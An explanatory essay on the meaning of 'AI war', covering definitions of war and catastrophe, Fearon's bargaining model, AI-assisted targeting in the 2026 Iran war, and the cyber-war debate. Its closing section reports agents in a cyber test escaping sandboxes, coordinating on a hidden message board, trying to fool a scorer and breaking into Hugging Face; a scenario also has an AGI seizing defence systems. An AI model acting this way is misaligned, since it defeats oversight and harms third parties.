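# "AI war": what the term means, and whether conflict would prevent or worsen an AI catastrophe

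## What counts as a war and what counts as an AI catastrophe

People use "AI war" loosely for wars that armies fight with AI systems, wars between states over who controls AI, and violent conflicts in which AI systems are themselves a side, against people or one another. Whether such a conflict would make an AI catastrophe more likely or could prevent one depends on what "war" and "catastrophe" mean, and the meanings of both words are less settled than they seem.

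Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Writers define both terms somewhat differently, but the differences matter little here. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. This can happen without malice, when a developer rewards a system for a measurable stand-in for what she wants and the system learns to pursue the stand-in instead. Misalignment is mostly a nuisance in a weak system, but it could be a disaster in a superintelligence because people might be unable to stop it.

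### Two kinds of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by source into malicious use, a competitive race, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue AIs" that escape human control. It puts automated warfare under the competitive race. Sorting by source is sensible for finding causes, but awkward for judging what a conflict would do, because one cause can lead to very different disasters. The same competitive pressure could push an army to automate its weapons and a company to release a system it cannot control.

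It helps to sort AI catastrophes by outcome. In a **loss-of-control catastrophe**, AI systems pursuing their own aims kill people on a mass scale or permanently take power from them. In a **war catastrophe**, people destroy one another on a mass scale in a war that AI made more likely or worse, even if no AI system has aims of its own. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes several routes to a war catastrophe, including a planning system that gives a false warning of an imminent attack and tools that make hidden nuclear launch sites easier to find and destroy. Clarke and Whittlestone find it hard to tell a plausible story in which autonomous weapons directly cause a global catastrophe, and worry more that such weapons raise the risk of one.

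Clarke and Whittlestone reserve "global catastrophe" for serious damage to human well-being across the world, such as a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people. Hendrycks and colleagues use "existential" for a worse catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover. Extinction and a permanent dystopia would both qualify, so losing control of AI could be existential even if most people survived.

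A single event can make an AI catastrophe less likely and a devastating war more likely. In a hypothetical case, a missile strike destroys the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips. For some years nobody can train much larger AI systems, so researchers gain time to work out how to control them, and a loss-of-control catastrophe plausibly becomes less likely. But the strike also starts fighting between two nuclear-armed alliances. If the chance of losing control falls by two percentage points and the chance of a devastating war rises by four, the strike has made the world more dangerous, even though it slowed AI as its planners hoped.

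Even the two-point fall is an assumption. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that conflict in general makes other catastrophes harder to prevent because it erodes international trust and cooperation. A government at war might also cut corners on safety to get a useful system sooner. The claim that a war would "reduce AI risk" is therefore incomplete until someone says which risk it would reduce and how.

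### Three tests of war

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz defined war as an act of force to compel an enemy to do our will, and he held that it serves a political end. His definition depends on purpose, not the number of deaths, so it handles accidents reasonably well. Clarke and Whittlestone imagine automated border patrols that start firing on each other by mistake. By Clausewitz's definition, this becomes a war only when a government decides to use force to get something from the other side. But applying the definition requires outsiders to judge intentions, which governments have good reason to disguise.

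Researchers who compile statistics on war want a measurable definition. Correlates of War's *Inter-State Wars Codebook* (2023) requires sustained combat, organised armed forces, and at least 1,000 battle-related deaths among combatants within twelve months. The threshold comes from J. David Singer and Melvin Small, who, according to Correlates of War, also required both sides to have organisations able to conduct combat. Under that requirement, a massacre of people who cannot fight back does not count as a war, however many die.

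The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) uses the same number but counts deaths by calendar year and includes civilians killed in crossfire or under bombardment. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) sets the minimum for an armed conflict at 25 battle-related deaths in a year and the minimum for a war at 1,000. A conflict with 30 such deaths between November and February may be left out of the dataset because neither calendar year reaches 25, even though the same number between June and September would qualify it. The UCDP accepts this because different coders can apply the rule in the same way.

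UCDP's rules also restrict who can take part. At least one side in a state-based conflict must be the government of a state, and a non-governmental opponent must be an organised "group of people". Read literally, that phrase excludes an AI system acting on its own account. It was presumably written without AI in mind, so the exclusion shouldn't be given much weight, but it does mean that the standard statistics have no category for a war between humans and AI systems.

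International law defines armed conflict for a different purpose, which is to determine when the rules that protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians apply. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 cover declared wars and any other armed conflict between states, even when one of them denies that a state of war exists. Under the most widely used definition, from the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal's 1995 *Tadić* decision, an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other, or when there is protracted armed violence between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Fighting between states has no minimum number of deaths, so a brief exchange of fire can qualify even when too few people die for statisticians to count it as a war. Fighting inside a state has to reach a certain intensity, and the armed groups have to be organised.

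Suppose a misaligned AI system secretly releases an engineered pathogen, and hundreds of millions of people die without ever learning that they had an enemy. No armed forces have fought each other, and the system was removing people rather than compelling them. This is plainly not a war by the statistical tests, and it fits the other two tests badly. Most wars, in turn, come nowhere near a global catastrophe. UCDP registered 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, thirteen of which reached the level of war, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* press release. Organised violence of every kind killed around 244,600 people that year, the second-worst total since 1994. A catastrophe with hundreds of millions of dead would kill on the order of a thousand times as many.

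### Why rational parties would fight at all

If a war could make an AI catastrophe more or less likely, it matters what leads to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why two sides ever fight, since fighting harms both and they would do better to agree beforehand on whatever outcome the war would produce.

His model has two parties, A and B, who dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and B wins everything with probability 1 − *p*. Whoever wins, A loses an amount *a* by fighting and B loses an amount *b*, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B.

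A would rather settle than fight if it gets more than *p* − *a*. B would rather settle if it gets more than 1 − *p* − *b*, which means A gets less than *p* + *b*. So both sides prefer any split that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to fighting. These splits make up the **bargaining range**. Its width is *a* + *b*, the two sides' combined losses from war, so the range cannot be empty as long as fighting causes some loss.

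In a numerical example, the prize is worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would do damage worth 10 to A and 15 to B. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it accepts any offer of 50 or more. B can expect 40 − 15 = 25, so it will concede up to 75. Any division that gives A between 50 and 75 therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting, and the size of that range, 25, equals the total damage the war would do.

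The cost figures measure the damage of war relative to what a party stands to gain, so a state that values the prize very highly has a low cost even if it expects to lose many soldiers. The model also assumes that each party acts as a single rational agent. Fearon allows that leaders are sometimes irrational, or benefit from wars whose harms fall on others. He sets those explanations aside and identifies two others, private information and commitment problems.

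**Private information.** Suppose A still thinks it would win with probability 0.6, but B has a secret weapon and puts its own chance at 0.7 rather than 0.4. B now expects 70 − 15 = 55 from war. Given these beliefs, no deal is possible, because A wants at least 50 and B at least 55, and there is only 100 to share.

Disagreement alone does not explain the war, though. Two rational parties who disagree about the odds should realise that each knows something the other doesn't, and they would find a deal if they pooled what they know. But each gains by bluffing, and some secrets lose their value once told. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to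 believe Japan's boasts about the quality of its troops, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat it. The abilities of an unreleased AI system could be a similar secret, because a rival would struggle to verify claims about them and demonstrating them would be risky.

War can also break out when both sides agree on the odds but A is unsure how much B minds fighting. Suppose the original numbers hold, except that A thinks there is an 80% chance that war would cost B 15 and a 20% chance that it would cost B only 5. In the second case B is tougher and would concede no more than 65. A can demand 65 and be sure to get it. Or it can demand 75, which succeeds four times in five and otherwise brings a war worth 50 to A, for an average of 70. A rational A therefore demands 75 and accepts a one-in-five risk of war. A tough B can't convince A just by saying it is tough, because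 a soft B would say the same. In July 1914 Russian diplomats warned that their country would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a party has to do something a bluffer would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops, which makes war more likely.

Later theorists found that a secret's effect depends on what it is about. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of that work, separates secrets about the cost of fighting from secrets about military strength. If both sides know the odds, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to strength, here 60 to 40, and each side will prefer it to war whatever its private costs are. If the odds are secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong party will settle only for a large share, and claiming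 one has to carry some risk of war, or weak parties would pose as strong ones. A hidden AI capability would usually be a secret about strength, which is harder to resolve by bargaining.

**Commitment problems** can prevent a lasting deal even when both sides know everything. Suppose they agree on 60 for A and 40 for B, but both know that in a year A's chance of winning a war will have risen to 0.9. B could then expect only 10 − 15 = −5 from fighting, so A could demand the whole prize and B would give way. A can promise today not to do this, and may mean it, but no court or police force can enforce the promise. B may therefore prefer to fight now, while its chances are better, which is the reasoning behind preventive attack.

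A large first-strike advantage creates a similar problem even when neither side's strength changes over time. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and only 0.45 if B does. A then needs at least 75 − 10 = 65 to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 55 − 15 = 40. Together they need 105, but there is only 100 to divide. Both would still prefer a 60–40 split to a war in which they attack simultaneously, but under any split, at least one of them gains by attacking first. Fearon doubts that this extreme case has occurred often, and he argues that leaders did not reason this way even in 1914. More often, a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range, which makes it easier for bluffing or miscalculation to prevent a deal.

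Sometimes the concession is itself a source of power. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid off Danish invaders and so gave them reason to come back for more. Advanced chips and data centres fit this description fairly well. Clarke and Whittlestone list them among the things states might come to fight over, and a state that hands over computing capacity to buy peace also gives its rival some of the means to make further demands.

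Fearon also considers whether wars happen because some prizes cannot be divided, and finds this explanation logically possible but weak. States can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions on other matters, and Mafia bosses have shared out construction contracts by lottery. Two rivals cannot both hold a decisive advantage in AI, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, but they could agree to share what the lead produces. The difficulty is a commitment problem, because the side without the lead would have to trust the leader to go on sharing.

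The same arithmetic applies to any A and B that have preferences, some chance of winning and something to lose by fighting, whether or not they are states. *Conflict*, a chapter in the textbook AI Safety Book, applies this reasoning to disputes among AI agents and between AI agents and people. The philosopher Simon Goldstein has used Fearon's model to ask whether humans and AGI would go to war.

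## How the term "AI war" is used

Most journalists who wrote about an "AI war" in 2026 meant the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February, in which American forces used AI to help pick targets. They did not mean a fight between humans and AGI. Other writers used the term for several quite different things.

### What different speakers mean

The news reports describe a **war fought with AI**, a war between human parties in which AI systems do a large share of the targeting, planning or fighting. In March 2026, GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* called the conflict "the first artificial intelligence war", after calling Syria the first social media war and Ukraine the first drone war. These labels refer to a new technology and imply nothing about who is in charge. According to the article, a human still makes the final decision on a strike. Scott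 Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says in the article that the military mostly uses AI for mundane work such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance and moving supplies.

A **war over AI** would be a war between states fought to stop, seize or delay a rival's AI development. No war so far clearly fits, and the nearest candidate is Iran's side of the Iran war. *The Iran War* (2026), an April 2026 article in *Small Wars Journal*, was subtitled "A War With or Against the AI Sector?" because Iran had struck AI infrastructure in the Gulf states and threatened the offices and staff of American AI companies. *The AI Struggle for Middle Earth in the U.S.-Israel War on Iran* (Athanasiadis, 2026) reports that Iranian rockets hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on the third day of the war. But Iran was also hitting airports, oil fields and desalination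 plants, and *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (Feldstein, 2026) counts more than eighty energy facilities among Iran's targets. The data centres seem to have been one of many targets chosen because a strike there would do damage, and there is little sign that Iran was trying to keep anyone from building better AI.

A **war between humans and AI** is an organised, violent conflict in which AI systems pursue their own aims against people. Examples come from writing about the future. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) describes what pessimists about AGI expect. In one version, bands of survivors enter "a destructive war with the intelligent machines". Zweibelson notes that several film franchises have the same plot.

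His article opens with a **war among AI systems**, in which systems with different aims attack one another regardless of what people do. In the scenario, OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, and China follows in 2027, partly through theft. The US government seizes control of the American systems, and the two powers settle into what Zweibelson calls an "AI Cold War". The American AGI insists that only it can stop a Chinese attack, and on 27 May 2030 it takes over all US defence systems. Within twelve hours, the Chinese AGI judges the threat nearly certain and responds. The two systems invisibly destroy each other and almost all advanced technology, and people wake up to conditions like those of the seventeenth century, without knowing which side won.

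Zweibelson wrote the scenario to provoke military readers, and it isn't an evidence-based forecast. It does show how a conflict can change type. The conflict starts as a rivalry between governments, but by the last day they are bystanders.

The term also has looser uses. "AI cold war" means a rivalry short of fighting, which may or may not exist. Zweibelson also writes of "three warring AI tribes", meaning people who disagree about where AI is heading. In March 2026 The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* stretched "AI warfare" to cover fake images and videos that Iran made with AI. Business headlines about "AI wars" between companies usually mean competition for customers, engineers and chips. Most of these uses are harmless metaphors. "AI cold war" is the least harmless, because the original Cold War included preparations for actual war, as does the AI cold war Zweibelson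 describes.

### The war on Iran

The American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began at 1:15 in the morning on 28 February 2026, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The number of targets hit passed 5,500 by 11 March and 13,000 by 6 April, an average of about 340 a day over 38 days.

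Central Command did not name the AI tools it used. Manson reported on 6 March, in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that they included the Maven Smart System, citing unnamed people familiar with the operations. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts find objects of interest in drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Google, the first contractor, declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir built the current system, which also runs Claude, a large language model from Anthropic.

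Before Maven, officers typed targets into spreadsheets, made slides to show them on a map, and sent commanders written analysis in separate documents. Maven replaces most of that. It combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, in one display. According to Feldstein, in Iran it then identified and ranked possible targets, produced coordinates, recommended a weapon for each, and drafted a legal justification for the strike. The finished package went to a commanding officer for approval, and the whole process took "four clicks".

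Maven could greatly reduce the number of people needed for targeting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an army demonstration in which twenty people using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. The increase in the number of strikes is smaller. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the first day in Iran as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, fourteen years before Project Maven began.

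### Who approved the strikes

Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that the tools "assist human experts" and do not make targeting decisions. Cooper also said, in an 11 March video covered by DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, and the company and the Pentagon failed to agree on terms, so the defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute suggests officials wanted to keep the option of autonomous strikes open, but it isn't evidence that they used it in Iran.

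It is harder to say how much judgment an officer's approval involved. The Pentagon has pursued a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 essay for the magazine *Noema*, the defence analyst John Arquilla calculates that this would leave under four seconds for each strike. Feldstein describes the same goal as one decision every 72 seconds. The two figures agree if twenty people share the work, the size of the team in the army's demonstration.

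The actual pace in Iran was much slower. Arquilla puts it at around 500 targets a day in the opening weeks and calculates that this left just under three minutes for each. That would be right if a single officer had reviewed every target, one after another, around the clock. With several reviewers, or with a list that planners had largely prepared before the war, each target could have had much more attention. The average makes it easy to see how officers might have approved strikes with little review, but it doesn't show that they did.

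The worst known mistake came on the first day, when American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon investigation, reports that an analyst had spotted some of the changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database.

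Bloomberg's sources also said the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to check targets, and that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that in October retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

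The Pentagon had not released its findings when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the war in late November, so any account of Minab is provisional. Based on what is known, people probably approved the strike on a school there after relying on software that used a false record, and AI did not make the decision itself.

### Whether it was the first AI war

An essay in The Jakarta Post, written twenty-nine days into the war, makes the strongest claim for the label. It concedes that armed forces have used AI for decades, but only at single steps. A person still read the intelligence, chose the target, authorised the strike and assessed the damage, so a war could go no faster than people could plan it. In Iran, the essay argues, connected AI systems removed that limit by running the entire kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to checking whether the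 strike destroyed it) "without human processing between steps". One system matched weapons to targets in ninety seconds. Another assessed the damage and automatically put surviving sites back on the list for the next wave.

Gloria Shkurti Özdemir disagrees in *The Iran case and evolution of AI in battlefield operations* (2026), published in the Turkish newspaper *Daily Sabah*. She argues that "first" is wrong because the same methods had already been tested in Ukraine and Gaza. She prefers to speak of a "new threshold", with Iran as a larger and more systematic version of what came before. She also points out that American forces had reportedly already used Maven in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela.

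The earlier record supports her. An American general described the war in Ukraine as Project Maven's "laboratory", according to an October 2026 NDTV article, although the project deliberately withheld precise targeting data then. In Gaza, AI played a much more direct part in the killing. The Israeli military used the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, to pick out buildings, and Lavender to flag people as suspected militants. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks, by Feldstein's account, and was wrong in roughly one case in ten. Officers sometimes spent as little as twenty seconds on each recommendation. A third system, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people flagged so that the military could strike them when they came home.

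American use goes back further. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that AI-enabled warfare is "not new to the Middle East".

Arquilla's essay implies a different objection to the label, though the label is not its subject. He sees the Iran campaign as an old strategy carried out with faster software. American air forces have long hoped to win wars by bombing an enemy's homeland, and in his view this failed in Korea and Vietnam and has now failed in Iran. Later events fit his view so far. By July, according to O'Connor, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces and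 oil tankers.

Arquilla sees the real break with the past in Ukraine. The Ukrainians have many more drones than trained operators, so one person may now guide several drones to the battle area and pick out targets. AI then takes over for the final attack. It also takes over when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. He regards these uses of AI as the first steps towards weapons that fight without a human in the loop.

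Part of this disagreement is about facts. The Jakarta Post essay describes a process in which people play no part between the first detection and the final authorisation. Central Command says AI does the first filtering and human analysts then verify what it found. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes a distinction between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling the kill chain". Central Command has an obvious interest in claiming that AI only supports it, because commanders answer for unlawful strikes. But the essay's details are hard to check because the command won't name its tools, and in most other accounts an officer approves each package.

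The essay's boldest claim is that LUCAS, a one-way attack drone, found its own aim point and struck with "no human authorization in the final phase". Central Command's fact sheet confirms that American forces used LUCAS drones but does not describe their guidance. Even if the claim is true, finding an aim point on a target that someone has already assigned is a much narrower task than choosing what to attack. It also sounds much like what Arquilla reports from Ukraine.

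The essay's narrower claim, that human planning no longer set the pace, is more plausible. According to Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Feldstein quotes, the system raised the number of targets the US could hit from under a hundred a day to five thousand. If that is even roughly right, an average of 340 a day was far below what the software allowed, and something else limited the campaign, probably aircraft, munitions or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

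The rest of the disagreement would remain even if the writers agreed on all the facts, because they apply different tests for what counts as an AI war. The Jakarta Post essay asks whether human planning still limits the speed of the war. Shkurti Özdemir asks whether anyone had used AI this way before. Arquilla asks whether machines have changed how wars are fought and won, and by that test a Ukrainian drone that finishes its attack on its own counts for more than a thousand strikes from a target list that was produced faster. Feldstein thinks the people who use the label "aren't wrong", but that the scale is what's new.

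Calling the Iran war the "first AI war" seems easiest to defend on the basis of scale. The war was fought with AI, since AI systems did a large share of the targeting, and it was apparently the first major war in which the United States relied on them so heavily. But the war in Gaza was also fought with AI, and it came earlier, so "first" is the hardest part of the label to defend.

### Sliding from one sense to another

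In April 2026 The Telegraph India published an article about Maven and the strikes on Iran. It quotes Hawkins, who insists that the systems are "exactly what they are, tools", and it describes software that sorts data and helps officers find targets. Its last line is "The future we feared in Hollywood movies is already here." The article doesn't name the films, but the famous ones are about machines that turn on people. The last line therefore changes the subject from a war fought with AI to a war between humans and AI, though the article describes only the first.

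The line is probably rhetorical. But a reader who took it literally would see the campaign's strikes on 13,000 targets as evidence that AI systems attack people for reasons of their own, and so as evidence about a loss-of-control catastrophe. People ordered the campaign, so the strikes are better evidence about the effects of haste and bad data in wars between people. Those effects are relevant to the chance of a war catastrophe, although the Iran war itself came nowhere near one.

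The same shift in meaning can also falsely reassure people. Software that did what its users asked in 2026 is very weak evidence of what a misaligned superintelligence would do, but someone who learns that officers approved the strikes may decide that a war between humans and AI was only a film plot.

Someone who confuses the two dangers is also likely to choose the wrong remedy. More time to check each target against a recent satellite image might have saved the school in Minab, but it would not help restrain an AI system that had stopped following orders.

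## Definitions that would make the term precise

A precise definition of "AI war" has to specify who the parties are, whose aims the fighting serves, what the parties are fighting over, and how much violence counts as a war. Most speakers specify only one of these.

### Whose aims the war serves

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, worry about an artificial superintelligence (ASI) arriving in a world where states still go to war. They distinguish "ASI-enabled warfare", in which a state uses the superintelligence to fight for global domination, from "ASI-directed warfare", in which the superintelligence fights for domination on its own behalf. The weapons and victims could be the same in both, but a government could end an ASI-enabled war it had started and could not end an ASI-directed one.

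The labels are a little misleading. A superintelligence might pick every target and issue every order in a campaign that a government had asked for. It would be directing the war in the ordinary sense, but Carayannis and Draper would call the war "enabled" because they classify wars by whom the system fights for. Draper points out in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, the preprint of the same article, that a war can also change from one kind to the other partway through.

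The pair omits wars fought with weaker AI, such as the Iran war, and wars between superintelligences. A later book chapter, *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace* (Carayannis and Draper, 2023), raises the possibility of a war over AI, in which one state attacks another to deny it a "game-changing" superintelligence. AI would be the cause of that war but might do none of the fighting.

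Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses "war" more narrowly. The report covers catastrophes that come mainly from human decisions about how to use very powerful AI, and it ignores any in which AI systems clearly act against their operators' decisions. Martin gives three ways in which AI could lead to a catastrophic war:

- It could speed up weapons development and make the future look all-or-nothing, which raises the stakes between great powers.
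- It could produce weapons more destructive than nuclear ones.
- Automated systems could miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence, and so cause an escalation that nobody intended.

Martin illustrates this with a story called the "60-Second War", in which the United States and China fall out over Taiwan and the development of AGI and race to build bioweapons, drone swarms and new nuclear weapons. China then invades Taiwan, and the global conflict that follows is worse than a nuclear war. This war is fought with AI and at least partly over AI, so one conflict can fit two senses of the term.

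Martin rates the war category as high in severity and moderate in plausibility, but says such scores rest on intuition. Martin's rule for sorting disasters is more useful for definitions. If AI-designed weapons wipe out humanity in a war, the disaster counts as "war". If they do so in another context, such as terrorism, it counts as "decay". If a misaligned AI uses them to take over, the report doesn't cover it. This rule makes sense in a report about misuse, but it means that Martin's estimate for "war" is not an estimate of the chance of a war between humans and AI.

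### The argument over "cyber war"

The earlier debate about cyber war also raised the question of how much violence a war needs. In his 2012 article *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, Thomas Rid of King's College London took three criteria from Clausewitz. An act of war must have a political motive, be a means to an end, and be at least potentially lethal. Rid argued that no cyber attack on record had met all three, and that what people called cyber war was better described as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

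In the best reply to Rid, *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, Stone (2012) argued that Rid had conflated force, violence and lethality. In Stone's reading, Clausewitz's definition uses "force" to mean the capacity to cause physical change. Violence is one thing that force can produce, and it can damage objects as well as people. An act of war therefore has to involve force and some violent effect, but it doesn't have to kill anyone.

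Stone's main example is a pair of American air raids in 1943 on Schweinfurt, the Bavarian town that made almost all of Germany's ball bearings. The raids killed 203 and 276 people on the ground, but these deaths were incidental to the attack on the factories. Rid had used "sabotage" to describe attacks whose main targets are things. Stone answers that by this standard the Schweinfurt raids were sabotage, as was most Western warfare since then, because it has been aimed at breaking an enemy's equipment as an alternative to killing people.

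The example is weaker as an objection to Rid's lethality criterion, which requires only that an act of war be potentially lethal. The raids met that criterion, since they killed 479 people on the ground. They still show that an attack on things can be an act of war, and that sabotage and war can overlap.

Stone also considers whether tapping at a keyboard is too slight to count as force. He compares it to using a stiletto, which is designed to turn a gentle push into a fatal wound. Technology multiplies the violence that a small force can do, and a cyber attack may simply multiply it more than a dagger does.

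Rid (2013), in *More Attacks, Less Violence*, replied that violence done through code is always indirect. Code can only hurt people by taking over a machine and using the energy already stored there, so any destruction is "parasitic on a target". That is true, but it doesn't seem to matter. An army that opens the floodgates of an enemy dam also kills with energy stored in the target, and it has clearly used force.

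Rid's other point holds up better. Sabotage need not be violent, and computers have made non-violent sabotage easier. In 1913 the union leader Arturo Giovannitti defined sabotage as disabling machinery temporarily, without destroying it, so that strike-breakers couldn't use it. In practice it was hard to stop a machine without damaging it. Software attacks can interrupt a process and leave the hardware intact, and the saboteur can work far from any crowd that might turn violent. Rid concludes that cyber attacks have reduced the violence in sabotage and espionage.

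Both men could be right, because Rid was mostly describing attacks that had happened and Stone was describing attacks that could happen. If a cyberattack blew up a chemical plant and killed thousands, Stone's definition would cover it, and I think Rid's three criteria would too if the attacker had a political purpose. No definition could support the forecast in Rid's title. Likewise, even if there has never been a war between humans and AI under some strict definition, that doesn't show there won't be one.

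### Four definitions

The debate helps settle one condition that all four kinds of war can share. Each side must use organised physical force against the other, and that force must kill at least 1,000 people, soldiers or civilians, within twelve months. Force counts as physical if it injures people or damages things, even if the attacker uses only code. The death threshold applies to the whole conflict, so a raid that kills nobody can still be part of a war.

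With that condition in place, the definitions can be short.

- A **war fought with AI** is a war between governments or organised armed groups, for aims that people chose, in which AI systems propose the target, plan the attack or carry it out in at least half of one side's attacks.
- A **war over AI** is a war between states in which at least one of them would not have fought except to stop, seize or delay the other's AI development.
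- A **war between humans and AI** is a war in which organised people fight AI systems that pursue aims nobody gave them, and that look for new ways to pursue those aims when people try to stop them.
- A **war among AI systems** is a war in which the opposing sides are AI systems with incompatible aims, and in which the systems would keep fighting even if the people responsible for them ordered a halt.

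Only the definition of a war over AI depends on what the parties are fighting about. The clause about looking for new ways is meant to exclude simple machines. A landmine also keeps killing after its owners have made peace, but it has no aim and does not adapt when someone fences off the field.

Deaths are a poor measure for a war among AI systems, which might wreck each other's data centres without killing anyone, so such a war needs an alternative threshold in money. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) quotes an early definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković under which either 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss would make a catastrophe global. At the implied rate of $1 million per death, $1 billion of physical destruction would correspond to 1,000 deaths. The $1 billion figure is crude,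 and it is a poor threshold for wars between people because sinking one modern warship could reach it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents worked together to break into a company's computers, though no one had told them to. This is the closest thing so far to an organised attack by AI systems on people, so it is a good first test for a definition of "AI war".

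The company was Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were copies of OpenAI models, each working on its own task with a set of software tools. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well they could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a particular program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, and had turned off some safeguards to see their full ability.

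The trouble had started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 8 May an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that it couldn't complete without internet access. It tried to get out, failed, and happened to leave a file in an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. On 12 May another agent deliberately left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. In late June agents took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, made some fixes, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

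The agents set up a new message board the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board, and that they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

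Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, because the weakness they were supposed to use didn't allow a break-in. They looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent the following days trying to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

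The agents were well organised. One sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Some agents recruited others, pressing those with little working time left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but teach the group something. The agents adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other, although coordination sometimes failed and led to conflict.

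The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July they found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet. The next day they got into the company's own servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. About 700 took part in all. By 13 July, when the intrusion ended, they had run commands on 41 servers, taken credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

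Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the following day, and announced the link publicly on 21 July. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The research model did most of the work, and OpenAI stopped all training and use of it on 25 July.

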